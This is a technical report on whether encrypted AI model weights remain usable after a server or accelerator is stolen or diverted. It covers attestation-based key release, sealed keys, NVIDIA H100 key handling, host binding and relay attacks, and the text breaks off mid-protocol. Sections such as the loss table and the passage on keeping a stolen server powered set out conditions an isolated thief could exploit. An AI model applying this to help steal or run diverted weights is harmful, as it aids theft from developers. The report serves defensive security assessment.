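# Whether encrypted model weights stay usable on a stolen or diverted accelerator

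## How an accelerator comes to hold a model key

Some AI developers deliver their models to machines that belong to someone else, such as a cloud company or a customer that will not let its data leave its premises. Such a developer can encrypt the model and arrange for only approved chips to receive the key. The method comes from confidential computing, a set of techniques for running a program inside a region of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for applying it to accelerators, the chips that do most AI computation. NVIDIA intends the architecture for model vendors whose customers want to process sensitive data in-house and rely less on metered access. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, and names Dell Technologies and SpaceXAI among the firms using the technique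 to protect proprietary models on customers' premises.

Suppose a server has been lawfully running an encrypted model in a customer's data centre, and then a burglar or an employee steals it, or the customer quietly passes it to a buyer the developer would have refused. The new holder, called the isolated holder here, leaves the network cable unplugged, so no message from the developer, the chip vendor or a regulator can reach the machine. What still stops the isolated holder from running the model?

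The procedure that delivers the model key does not stop someone from using the weights if the accelerator is later stolen or diverted, because the procedure ends when the key arrives. Any remaining obstacle must come from how the machine treats the key afterwards.

### Why the weights must be readable somewhere

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. To answer a prompt, the accelerator turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. It needs the decrypted weights to do this, because good encryption turns each weight into bits that bear no usable relation to the original number, and multiplying by those bits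 gives meaningless results.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference (running a trained model) requires, and so treat full decryption as unavoidable. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, that code and data must be in the chip's memory as plaintext while it works.

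Encryption at rest therefore protects only the stored file. A thief who copies the storage bucket or pulls the disk gets ciphertext, which can't be run without the key. The thief can still keep it in case the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher. The developer now has to control a very short secret, the model key, instead of guarding a file of perhaps a terabyte. Many systems add a layer called envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, held by a key management service, encrypts the first. A device then needs the service to decrypt the first key.

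The plaintext has to stay inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which consists of memory and processor time that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. On the main processor, this is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host's operator. The H100 has a similar protected region in its own memory that the host cannot read.

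Designs differ in which of these enclaves receives the model key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one in which only the accelerator can use the key, and the main processor passes along ciphertext it cannot read. In NVIDIA's architecture, the key goes to the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator over a separately encrypted link. The accelerator then holds readable weights and the keys for that link, but the model key stays in the virtual machine. Someone who takes only the accelerator card therefore does not have the model key, while an isolated holder of the whole server has both the accelerator and the virtual machine that holds the key.

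### The key release, step by step

Attestation is a signed statement from a hardware device that identifies the device and the firmware and software it runs. A key broker is the server that checks these statements and releases a model key only if they pass.

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each H100 during manufacture. Before the decryption key is released, the developer builds and signs a software image for the confidential virtual machine, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy specifying which hardware and software may receive that key. The steps below roughly describe the exchange that follows. Their outline comes from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the fresh public key in steps 3 and 5 from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and the H100 details from Gu and colleagues.

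1. The customer's operator starts the confidential virtual machine from the developer's image. As firmware and software load, the hardware records measurements of them, which are cryptographic hashes: change the software and the hash changes too.
2. A verifier, working with the key broker, sends the machine a nonce, a random number for one use only.
3. The processor and the accelerator produce signed evidence tied to that nonce. The H100 derives its signing key from a secret in the silicon combined with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would yield a different key. The evidence also carries a fresh public key, whose private half never leaves protected memory.
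4. The verifier checks the certificates that connect the signature to the manufacturer. An H100 has a chain of five, ending at NVIDIA's root certificate, and the verifier uses its own copy of the root because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks that NVIDIA has not withdrawn any of them. It then compares the measurements with approved values and confirms the nonce. Old evidence, unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature each lead to refusal.
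5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the public key from step 3 and sends it. The message may cross a network that the customer controls, but only the virtual machine with the private half can open it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads them onto the accelerator and starts to accept requests.

Without the public key in step 3, an uncompromised machine could supply the evidence and a different machine could collect the model key. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, uses the same binding. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how WCM ties a single-use challenge, a measurement of the running software and a transport key to one launch. An OPAQUE executive summed up the aim as "WCM protects the model from the customer",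 which is a fair description of the whole approach.

OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence that the exchange works in practice, because it runs broker and workload in one ordinary Python process with made-up attestation data and a placeholder key. Its 91 conformance checks skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU, so they test the protocol's logic but not the hardware. A valid signature also cannot distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted a genuine chip's signing key. Such physical attacks exist, but they are a separate problem from the one here, where the chip's protections hold and whoever has the chip simply uses it.

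### One decision, at one moment

In this sequence the developer's side makes a single decision, between steps 4 and 5. The timing is easier to see in the notation of the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. In simplified form, let the verifier send the nonce at time $t_N$ and appraise the evidence at $t_A$. The evidence counts as fresh if

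$$t_A - t_N < \text{threshold}.$$

The appraisal may also carry an expiry time $t_X$. Under the framework, whoever relies on the appraisal should then perform an operation at time $t_O$ only if $t_O < t_X$.

A server that handles every request itself can easily follow the warning by checking the time and refusing requests once the attestation has expired. A key broker performs only one operation, sending the key, at time $t_O$. The device may use the key again at a later time $t_D$, which appears in neither inequality. Even if the broker correctly records that the attestation expired months ago, that record has no effect on a device that already has the key and never contacts the broker.

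Even at the moment of the check, a fresh report can contain a measurement that the machine took when it last started. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), an IETF draft standard, defines freshness by the presence of the nonce, which lets the verifier determine that the device generated the evidence for the current appraisal. The values in that evidence may still be much older than the nonce, according to the IETF's architecture.

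For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management service offline and connecting it only when the enclave needs to decrypt the weights. This leaves fewer opportunities for an illegitimate request, but it does not shorten the lifetime of a key the service has already released.

A thief may be able to take the key broker along with the server. In NVIDIA's flow for virtual machines, the model provider loads its keys and policy into a key management service on the customer's premises rather than the developer's, so someone who empties the room may leave with both. The broker would still apply its policy, but the stolen server might still satisfy it, so cutting the external network connection would not necessarily prevent a new key release. Much would depend on whether the checks need a live response from the vendor.

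Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider putting the key management service inside the enclave. They read *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, as effectively requiring this for models that need its two highest levels of protection. With this design, the key never leaves protected memory and there is no external connection to attack. But the design is weaker against an isolated holder, because control over the key is then inside the hardware that can be stolen.

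After the key is released, whether the weights stay usable on a stolen or diverted accelerator depends on the device. It may erase the key after a time, stop until it receives fresh permission, or carry on running. Moving a server also normally means cutting its power, and whether the keys survive that depends on where the machine stored them.

### Running the model without being able to copy it

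Someone can run a model, giving it inputs and getting its outputs, without extracting it, which means obtaining the weights as a plain file. Confidential computing is designed almost entirely to prevent extraction. The program in the enclave must be able to decrypt the weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that it use them only as inference requires and not let them out through its communication channel.

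In an independent study, Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of data path between the main processor and an H100. They found that most of the metadata on the command channel was unencrypted, though the contents of the commands were encrypted. They could not determine the status of the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, because its software is closed. These are reasons for caution about whether the hardware prevents extraction of the weights. The findings matter little for an isolated holder who only wants to use the model, because the enclave decrypts the weights as part of its normal operation and the holder can use the model even if every protection holds.

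The difference affects how much harm the holder can do. A holder who extracts the weights can retrain the model and run as many copies as they have machines for. One who can only run the model is limited to the output of a single server, through whatever interface the developer's software offers, though one server may be enough for some uses.

Access control might stop a thief from using the model, since the service in NVIDIA's flow accepts only approved traffic. This depends on where callers are checked. If a gateway outside the enclave checks them, whoever has the machine can replace the gateway. If the measured software inside the enclave checks them, the holder needs a valid credential, which a customer who diverts its own server probably has.

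The usual threat model for these systems gives little weight to network isolation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* treats the platform operator as trusted for availability, accepts that the operator can delete the workload or block the network, and excludes physical attack. Gu and colleagues also place denial of service out of scope. Both positions are reasonable for a hosting contract, where a customer who disconnects the server mostly hurts itself. If the server is stolen, however, disconnecting it keeps any recall or refusal from arriving.

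A thief may instead keep the server online. It will still pass attestation, which checks the device's identity and software, because neither changed when the machine changed hands. The thief can keep receiving new keys and updates until somebody reports the loss or notices something odd, but each exchange gives the developer another chance to refuse or to test where the machine is. A thief who isolates the server avoids those tests but gets no new keys or updates, and has only what the device contained on the day of the theft. A countermeasure that works well against a connected thief may therefore do nothing against an isolated one. To the developer, isolation also looks just like a network fault at first.

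### How often this might happen

The best-known figures on missing AI chips concern smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers by early-2026 standards.

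The total amount of smuggling is uncertain. American indictments and press investigations have exposed somewhat more than ten schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers have built statistical models from those cases. Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, says the estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling stays hidden. If half of it does, the true total is twice the detected amount; if nine-tenths does, it is ten times as much.

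The figure mostly counts chips that never held a model key. An accelerator often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and Feldgoise identifies each of these sales as an opportunity for diversion. A chip that disappears from a warehouse before reaching a user has normally never run a developer's encrypted model, so no broker has released a model key to it. The buyer gets computing power, which export controls are meant to restrict, but no access to anyone's weights. A provisioned accelerator, meaning one that has passed attestation and received a model key or the means to unwrap one, goes missing later, from a working installation. Smuggling estimates do not count such devices separately.

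Weight theft is even harder to quantify. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat it as a threat to design against and give no count of incidents. The RAND report they rely on ranks defences by the attackers they should withstand. Its top two levels cover attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states, which could plausibly get a server out of a building. A risk estimate would need the number of provisioned accelerators in buildings that their model's developer does not control, and neither the smuggling models nor the security levels provide it.

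## Finding out what a taken device can still decrypt

When a provisioned accelerator goes missing, the developer needs to know whether the new holder can run the model with what they took. An assessor can work this out by asking four questions, in this order:

1. Does the equipment keep the model key, or everything needed to recover it, in storage that survives a loss of power?
2. If not, has the machine lost power or restarted since the key arrived?
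3. Does the holder also have the encrypted weights and the approved software image?
4. Does the holder have enough accelerators to fit the model in memory?

If the machine has stayed on and is still running the model, the decrypted weights are already in the accelerator's memory and the holder can simply carry on. The machine may not even need the key any more. After a restart it has to decrypt the weights again, and then everything must be present at once:

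$$\text{usable} = \text{still running} \;\lor\; (\text{key survives} \land \text{weights} \land \text{software} \land \text{memory})$$

If any item in the brackets is missing, a restarted machine can't run the model. The holder may be able to find the missing item elsewhere, though this is much easier for some items than for others.

### Keys that come back after a power cut

Memory chips and processor registers are volatile, meaning they lose their contents soon after the power goes, while disks, flash chips and fuses keep theirs. A fuse here is a microscopic link that the manufacturer sets once to write a number permanently into the silicon.

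A machine may be able to recompute a key after a restart even if the key was held only in volatile memory. At each full reset, NVIDIA's H100 deterministically generates the key that signs its attestations, according to the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). The inputs are the firmware and a secret in the silicon, and both survive a power cut, so the chip generates the same key again. If two parties instead agree on a key using fresh random numbers, it cannot be recovered once both have lost it.

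An assessor who learns that a machine "generates its keys at boot" still has to ask what the machine would need to produce the same key again, and whether all of it survives.

### Tessera

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) describes a way to protect models on edge devices such as phones and vehicles, where the accelerator shares its memory chips with the main processor. Nobody has built the chip yet, so Naskar measured the relevant delays on existing hardware and modelled the rest. But the paper fully describes how the key is handled, so readers can work out what a thief would get.

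The manufacturer gives each chip a pair of RSA keys, one public and one private. The private key goes into fuses, where only a secure enclave on the chip can use it. For each model, the developer picks a random 256-bit model key $k$, encrypts the weights with it, and makes a small file called a key blob:

$$B = \text{RSA-OAEP}(pk_{\text{dev}},\; k \parallel H_{\text{app}})$$

Here $pk_{\text{dev}}$ is the chip's public key and $\parallel$ means concatenation. $H_{\text{app}}$ is a hash of the certificate that signed the approved application. OAEP is a padding method that makes decryption fail if someone has altered the blob.

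To load the model, the operating system passes $B$ to the enclave, which decrypts it with the private key and checks that the application requesting the model matches $H_{\text{app}}$. The enclave then writes $k$ into the registers of a decryption engine, which sits between the memory and the accelerator and decrypts the weights in 64-byte pieces as they pass.

Those registers are volatile, and the chip clears them when it switches between programs, but the enclave can recover $k$ the same way after any restart. The private key is permanent, and $B$ is an ordinary file that the operating system can store anywhere. No step involves a server, a clock or a counter, and the published design describes no expiry or revocation, so someone who takes a complete device can run the model, even in isolation, until the hardware fails.

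The design protects the weights from copying. Naskar assumes an attacker who controls the operating system and can probe the memory chips, but such an attacker finds only ciphertext in those chips. $B$ is also useless on any other chip. But whoever has the device can run the approved application, and the design includes no way to distinguish a thief from the owner.

An expiry date would be hard to add afterwards. $H_{\text{app}}$ covers the signing certificate rather than a particular program, so every release signed with that certificate satisfies the same blob. If the developer ships a new version that refuses to run after a certain date, the holder can keep using the old one, unless the device separately blocks outdated software. The developer could put a minimum version number in future blobs, but blobs already on devices would keep working.

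A chip without its blob $B$ cannot decrypt the model. Whoever holds the chip may still obtain $B$ later, because the design does not require it to be secret and copies may exist in backups or on an update server.

### What NVIDIA's chips lose and keep

NVIDIA's chips also have a private key in fuses, but they use it to prove their identity, not to decrypt models. The other keys are mostly short-lived. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traced them on an H100 by modifying the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver. When a confidential virtual machine starts using the GPU, the driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Thirty-two belong to the eight copy engines that move data in and out of the GPU, and the other twelve belong to two control processors. All 44 protect traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and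 none is the model key.

Nertney describes the agreement as a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties create a shared secret over a line that others can read. A restart produces a new secret and therefore new keys, and the old keys are no longer useful.

The H100 keeps the decrypted weights in unencrypted memory and relies on a firewall around a protected region, which can take up about 90 per cent of the memory. An attacker would have to open the chip package to get past the firewall physically, and Gu and colleagues (2026) judge that this would probably destroy the chip.

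A reset clears nearly all of this. Nertney says the keys protecting the virtual machine's and GPU's memory disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. When an operator switches confidential mode on or off, the GPU resets and blocks access to its memory until the firmware has scrubbed it. This prevents a cold-boot attack, in which someone quickly restarts a machine and reads data that has not yet faded from memory.

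The model key stays in the virtual machine, whose memory is encrypted with a key that Gu and colleagues describe as ephemeral. Anything left in the memory chips is therefore unreadable once the virtual machine is gone.

The card keeps its fused identity key, its firmware, and a setting in a small memory chip that puts the GPU into confidential mode at the next reset. It can also recompute its attestation key. A restarted H100 can therefore prove that it is genuine and request a model key, but it can't decrypt any of the model by itself.

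Blackwell, the next generation, is probably the same in this respect. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the same kind of fused key and the same dependence on a processor that supports confidential virtual machines. Blackwell's main architectural addition is a faster link that lets the GPU reach the virtual machine's memory directly. This changes how the weights travel but gives no reason to think the model key would move to the card or become permanent. However, Nertney's explicit statement about erasure concerns Hopper.

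Someone holding a running server loses less from a GPU reset than from a restart of the virtual machine. A GPU reset wipes the decrypted weights, but the virtual machine may still have the model key and be able to load them again. Restarting the virtual machine destroys the key as well. A mistake with the GPU can force such a restart. According to an NVIDIA operations guide, if someone clears the GPU's "ready" setting after attestation, the driver fails to load, and the only remedy is to reset the whole virtual machine. A developer can prevent the weights from being reloaded after a GPU reset by having the software discard the model key as soon as they are first loaded.

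### How a sealed copy changes the answer

If the model key exists only in memory, a restarted server has to ask the key broker for it again. Some operators will dislike this. A brief power cut would take the model offline until the broker replied, and some sites have no outside connection at all. The usual remedy is sealing, in which the machine stores the key encrypted so that it can recover the key only in an approved software state. In simplified form, let $s$ be a secret in the machine's security hardware and $m$ the measurements of the software at startup. The machine derives a wrapping key from both and saves the result to disk:

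$$w = \text{KDF}(s, m), \qquad C = \text{Enc}_w(k)$$

KDF is a function that derives a key from its inputs. A different machine has a different $s$, and altered software changes $m$. In either case, KDF produces the wrong key $w$, and $C$ cannot be decrypted.

A thief who takes the whole server changes neither the hardware nor the approved software, which the thief wants to run because it answers prompts. The server therefore starts up, derives the same $w$ and recovers the model key. Tessera's blob is similar to a sealed key, except that the developer, not the machine, creates it. It too opens on one device for approved software, as often as the holder likes.

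The GPU has to pass attestation again after the restart, but the isolated holder cannot reach NVIDIA's online attestation service. Nertney mentions local verification for sites with no outside connection, and cautions that a local verifier's information about revoked certificates may be out of date. With a sealed key and a local verifier, the whole restart can happen offline. If the software tracks a usage allowance only in volatile memory, the restart also resets the count to zero.

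An assessor therefore cannot tell from the accelerator's model number whether a restart will leave the device unable to decrypt the weights. Two servers with identical H100s can differ because one developer's software image seals the key and the other's does not. An image might also save the key to an encrypted disk, in which case the assessor has to find out whether the disk's key survives a restart. The developer can check all this in its own image and deployment records, preferably before a device goes missing.

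### The weights, the software and enough chips

A key that survives on a stolen device is useful only with the encrypted weights. Some servers keep those weights on their own disks, while others fetch them from network storage at each start. If a server that fetches its weights is taken by itself and restarted, it has nothing to decrypt. The developer should still assume that a determined holder has a copy of the encrypted file.

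The software image must be the approved one, which is normally on the same disk. With a sealed key or a Tessera blob, a holder who writes a different program to run the model will not get the key. Any restriction built into the approved program, such as a login or a limit on what it will do, therefore still applies after the theft.

For the number of chips, a rough minimum is

$$n \ge \left\lceil \frac{P \, b}{f M} \right\rceil$$

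where $P$ is the number of weights, $b$ the bytes per weight, $M$ the memory of each accelerator and $f$ the fraction of it that can hold protected data. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 GB each, and 90 per cent of that is 72 GB. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least 14 of them, and at half a byte each at least 7, before allowing any memory for the requests themselves. An ordinary eight-GPU server might therefore hold the smaller version and not the larger. Someone who has extracted weights can compress them to fit whatever hardware is available. The isolated holder can't do this, because only the approved software ever handles the plaintext.

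Decrypting the model may also require a complete supported configuration. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list a confidential mode for one GPU at a time, on Hopper and Blackwell, and another for eight Hopper GPUs together with the four switches that connect them. Software built for the eight-GPU mode may not start on only five of those GPUs. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one security domain, so a thief might have to take a whole rack to get a working system. Whether part of a rack would run the model depends on what the developer's software image and policy allow.

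An edge device is much more convenient to steal because the developer has already chosen a model that fits on it, and the chip, the blob, the weights and the application are usually all in the same case.

### Four kinds of loss

The table assumes that the holder is isolated and has enough chips, that the hardware's protections work, and that the encrypted weights and software are on the server's own disk. It also assumes that the developer has not tied the key to a particular host or site. "Sealed" means that the server has a copy of the model key that it can reopen after a restart.

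| What the holder has | Tessera | NVIDIA, key only in memory | NVIDIA, key also sealed on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator alone, powered off | Usable only with the blob, weights and application | Not usable | Not usable |
| Whole server or device, restarted | Usable | Not usable without a new key release | Usable |
| Whole server or device, kept powered but cut off | Usable | Usable until the virtual machine restarts | Usable, also after a restart |
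| Data centre seized in place | Usable | Usable until a restart, then only with a working key broker on site | Usable, also after a restart |

Whether a stolen card can still decrypt the weights depends on which component can open the sealed copy of the key. Under the table's assumption, only the server's security hardware can open it, so the card can't decrypt the weights without the server. In the alternative design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, only the accelerator can use the model key. If a developer sealed the key to the accelerator there, the card and a few copied files might be enough to decrypt the weights.

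Keeping a server powered during a theft is awkward but possible. Many servers have more than one power supply, so a thief can move the cords to a battery one at a time, although an eight-GPU server would need a large battery and a short journey. The thief then has to avoid every later restart. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fault forces each server to restart at random about once every 90 days. If the key is only in memory, the chance that a given server still has the model after $t$ days is

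$$e^{-t/90}$$

which falls to one half after about 62 days. A model that needs two such servers at once reaches that point after 31 days. The holder also can't install any update that requires a restart. This is a real limit, but a developer could hardly rely on it, since a well-kept machine might run for much longer than the average.

The worst case for the developer is that a government, an armed group or the operator itself seizes the data centre in place. The power stays on, and the storage, spare parts and perhaps the staff are all there. If the key broker is also in the building, the machines may be able to get their keys again after a restart. While the developer still has a connection, it can try to shut down every virtual machine, which erases keys held only in memory. Cutting the site's electricity from outside would have the same effect without a network connection, at least once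 the backup generators ran out. If the keys are sealed, neither action has a lasting effect.

### Erasing keys when someone tampers

A device can also erase its secrets deliberately when it detects an attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, sets out requirements for this at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. For accelerators that handle the most sensitive weights, the draft calls for tamper protection wherever confidential data exists as plaintext, including the computing cores, not only around the component that stores the keys.

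The draft is less definite about how a device should respond to tampering. The response "may include zeroization of sensitive data", which means overwriting it, and each organisation chooses its mechanisms according to the threats it expects. An accelerator that detected an intrusion and raised an alarm but kept its key might therefore still comply. The draft also requires a hardware key store that the host cannot read, which makes the key harder to copy but no less permanent. Since commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, a developer can't get the protection the draft describes just by buying current products.

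A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a single sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks it eighth in importance in an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts and officials. The module would have no operating system or drivers, only a narrow interface for running the model. Its tamper protection would go beyond FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, with active intrusion detection, zeroization (erasing stored secrets), a hardened enclosure, and defences against attacks that measure electromagnetic signals or power use. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against state attackers, and think the complete module is probably several years from production.

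These measures target someone who attacks the hardware to extract the weights, which an isolated holder doesn't need to do. The holder can unplug a server and plug it in somewhere else, or leave it in place and change the locks on the building. Neither involves opening a case or attaching a probe, so a sensor for those things has nothing to detect. The proposed module would also have a monitor that checks for invalid operations, but the holder would be sending ordinary prompts.

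The module could even help a thief. If its weight store keeps its contents without power, the thief no longer has to find the encrypted weights, the software image and a matching server separately. Whether the thief could decrypt the weights would then depend largely on whether the module needed an outside key at each start. According to Gekker and colleagues, designers still have to settle who generates, holds and rotates the keys.

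A developer could widen the definition of tampering to include seizure, so that the device erases its keys when someone moves it, disconnects its power, opens the rack or sets off the room's alarm. The SL5 draft already requires intrusion sensors in rooms that contain protected systems, and guards who respond within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its material. A developer could make the same alarm trigger key erasure. If the key is in permanent storage, the device also needs a battery or another energy reserve to erase it after a thief disconnects the power.

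False alarms would be tolerable where a key broker can quickly issue a new key, since the model would be offline only while the server restarted and loaded its weights. They would be more disruptive at a remote site with no connection, where the operator is also most likely to have asked for a sealed key.

Sensors in the room work against a burglar but much less well against an operator who decides to keep the machines, because the operator controls the room and can switch off the alarm beforehand and keep the power steady. To stop that operator, the device would have to erase its keys or stop working when it failed to receive something the operator could not supply.

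## Tying the key to particular host machines

Host binding makes a model key usable only when the accelerator sits in a particular server or site. The server is the easiest thing to make an accelerator depend on. A thief who takes only the accelerators won't have it, although an operator who keeps the machines will.

Binding a key to a chip doesn't tie the key to a particular host machine. The key blob in Naskar's Tessera, for instance, opens on its own chip in any machine. According to *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on a cluster, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU in confidential mode needs a processor that also supports confidential computing, and the attestation starts from that processor. But any processor of the right type will work. Someone could put a stolen H100 into a different server, connect it to the network, start the approved software image and receive a model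 key, unless the key broker's policy lists the machines it will accept.

A developer can apply host binding when a key is released or when it is stored. The key broker can refuse to release a key to an unfamiliar combination of server and accelerator, or the developer can store the key in a form that the equipment can unwrap only inside its original server. Only the stored form hinders an isolated holder, who never requests a key from the broker.

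### Keys that open only in their own server

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, usually on a server's motherboard, that stores keys and keeps a record of the software the machine has loaded. It keeps the record in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software can't write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the existing one:

$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \parallel m)$$

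Here $H$ is a hash function and $m$ is the measurement of the next component to load, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they load. A developer can create a key that never leaves the TPM and can be used only while certain PCRs hold approved values. This is the sealing described earlier, with the TPM supplying the machine's secret. An accelerator in another server cannot access that secret.

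In *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, Bang and Lee tied a model to a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, using a TPM implemented in firmware. They encrypted two layers of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with a key held in the TPM, so a copy of the files cannot produce valid outputs without that TPM. This raised the time for the first run from 100 to 127 milliseconds but did not slow later runs. Bang and Lee assume an attacker who controls all the software on the device but does not attack the hardware. A TPM is far too slow to decrypt a terabyte of weights, so for a large model it would decrypt only the model key, and a faster processor would use that key to decrypt the weights.

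Cloud servers often provide a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the physical chip. If the host's operator runs that program, the operator can read what it stores. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) therefore tell tenants not to keep secrets in a virtual TPM. A developer who sealed a whole model key to one run by the operator could expose the key to the operator, whom the encryption was supposed to keep out.

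Splitting the key avoids this. The developer picks a random number $a$ as long as the model key $k$ and computes

$$b = k \oplus a$$

where $\oplus$ combines the two bit by bit. The accelerator stores $a$ and the host stores $b$. Either number alone is random and gives no information about $k$, while an enclave that receives both can recombine them at each start. The developer could also derive a wrapping key from a secret in each device:

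$$w = \text{KDF}(s_{\text{chip}},\; s_{\text{host}},\; m)$$

Moving the accelerator to another host changes $s_{\text{host}}$, and replacing the accelerator changes $s_{\text{chip}}$, so in both cases the machine computes the wrong $w$. Rezabek and colleagues mention an earlier design, TGX, that similarly derives keys from a TPM and an Intel enclave together. Existing hardware could hold the host's share. The accelerator's share is harder to store because the H100's permanent key only proves the chip's identity, so the chip would probably need a new function.

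### Checking the host before releasing a key

Current products mostly check the host when the key is released. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can check the processor and GPUs together. According to Intel (2026), software on the server collects one report from the confidential virtual machine and another from the GPU's driver, and submits them together. Intel checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and returns a signed token with both results. One request can cover eight GPUs, and the token contains an identifier for each. A developer could therefore write a policy that accepts only a specific set of eight GPUs with a specific processor.

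However, submitting two reports together doesn't prove that they came from the same server. Intel's architecture even allows the GPU to be in a remote server. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, adds a field that records whether the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". Under the draft, a broker is expected to release secrets only if all the components are bound and trusted, but the field is optional. A broker that relies on host binding should therefore require the value "true".

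The draft also assumes that the set of GPUs never changes after setup. The host must block any GPU added while the machine is running, because the token describes the machine only as it was when it produced its evidence. The draft also assumes that GPUs don't pass confidential data directly to one another over links such as NVLink. A large model spread across several GPUs normally needs such a link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt NVLink traffic, but the draft's trust model does not yet cover that case.

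A simpler policy is a list of permitted processors. Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), puts an identifier for the physical platform into the certificate that accompanies each report. The broker can look up this identifier and refuse machines that aren't on the list.

Google maintains a public list for its own cloud. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to extract the platform identifier, download the matching record, and read the machine's zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also writes a hash of the customer's project number, zone and instance number into the attestation report, so that evidence from one virtual machine can't be used as evidence for another. Flashbots, a company that runs confidential servers for cryptocurrency markets, has built the lookup into its verification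 software. The lookup takes a single web request but works only for Google's machines.

The date in the record is when the server was provisioned, not when someone visited the rack. If somebody removed the server the next day, its record would presumably show the old zone until Google changed it. The list also covers all of Google's hosts of this type, so a developer who wants to bind a key to one server has to keep a much shorter list.

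### Evidence from the wrong machine

Ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine and what software is on it, but not which building it is in, so a server can produce the same valid report in a guarded data centre or a garage. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's GPU attestation has this limit too.

The report may also come from a different machine. In a relay attack, an attacker's machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a legitimate one and returns that machine's answer as its own. The fresh public key in the key-release exchange defeats the simplest relay. Using two separate reports leaves more room for fraud, since both can be genuine and recent but come from different machines. *CCxTrust* (2024) describes how an attacker could combine reports from a confidential virtual machine and a TPM on different machines, and proposes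 a single composite report to prevent this.

*Proof of Cloud*, first posted in October 2025, extends this to an attacker who owns and coordinates several machines. Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at Flashbots, were concerned with physical attacks on servers rather than stolen models. Researchers had shown that equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the keys that sign attestations. Chip vendors exclude such attacks from their threat models, so a remote user needs some assurance that the server is somewhere nobody will attempt one.

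Their protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), combines two roots of trust, meaning two parties whose signatures the verifier accepts without further proof. Intel vouches for the processor. The cloud provider vouches for the TPM by signing a certificate for it, which it should do only for servers in its own buildings. DCEA then has to establish that the processor and the TPM are in the same server. In the more demanding version, a customer rents a whole physical server and may have tampered with any of the software beneath the confidential virtual machine. The protocol works roughly as follows:

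1. When the server starts, a feature of Intel's processors called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software, including the virtual TPM program, into PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two PCRs hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement that vouches for the new key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the key's public half into its own report, which Intel's hardware signs.
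4. The verifier sends a nonce and gets back a report from the processor and another from the virtual TPM. It checks the signatures, the nonce and the hash, and then compares the measurements in the two reports.

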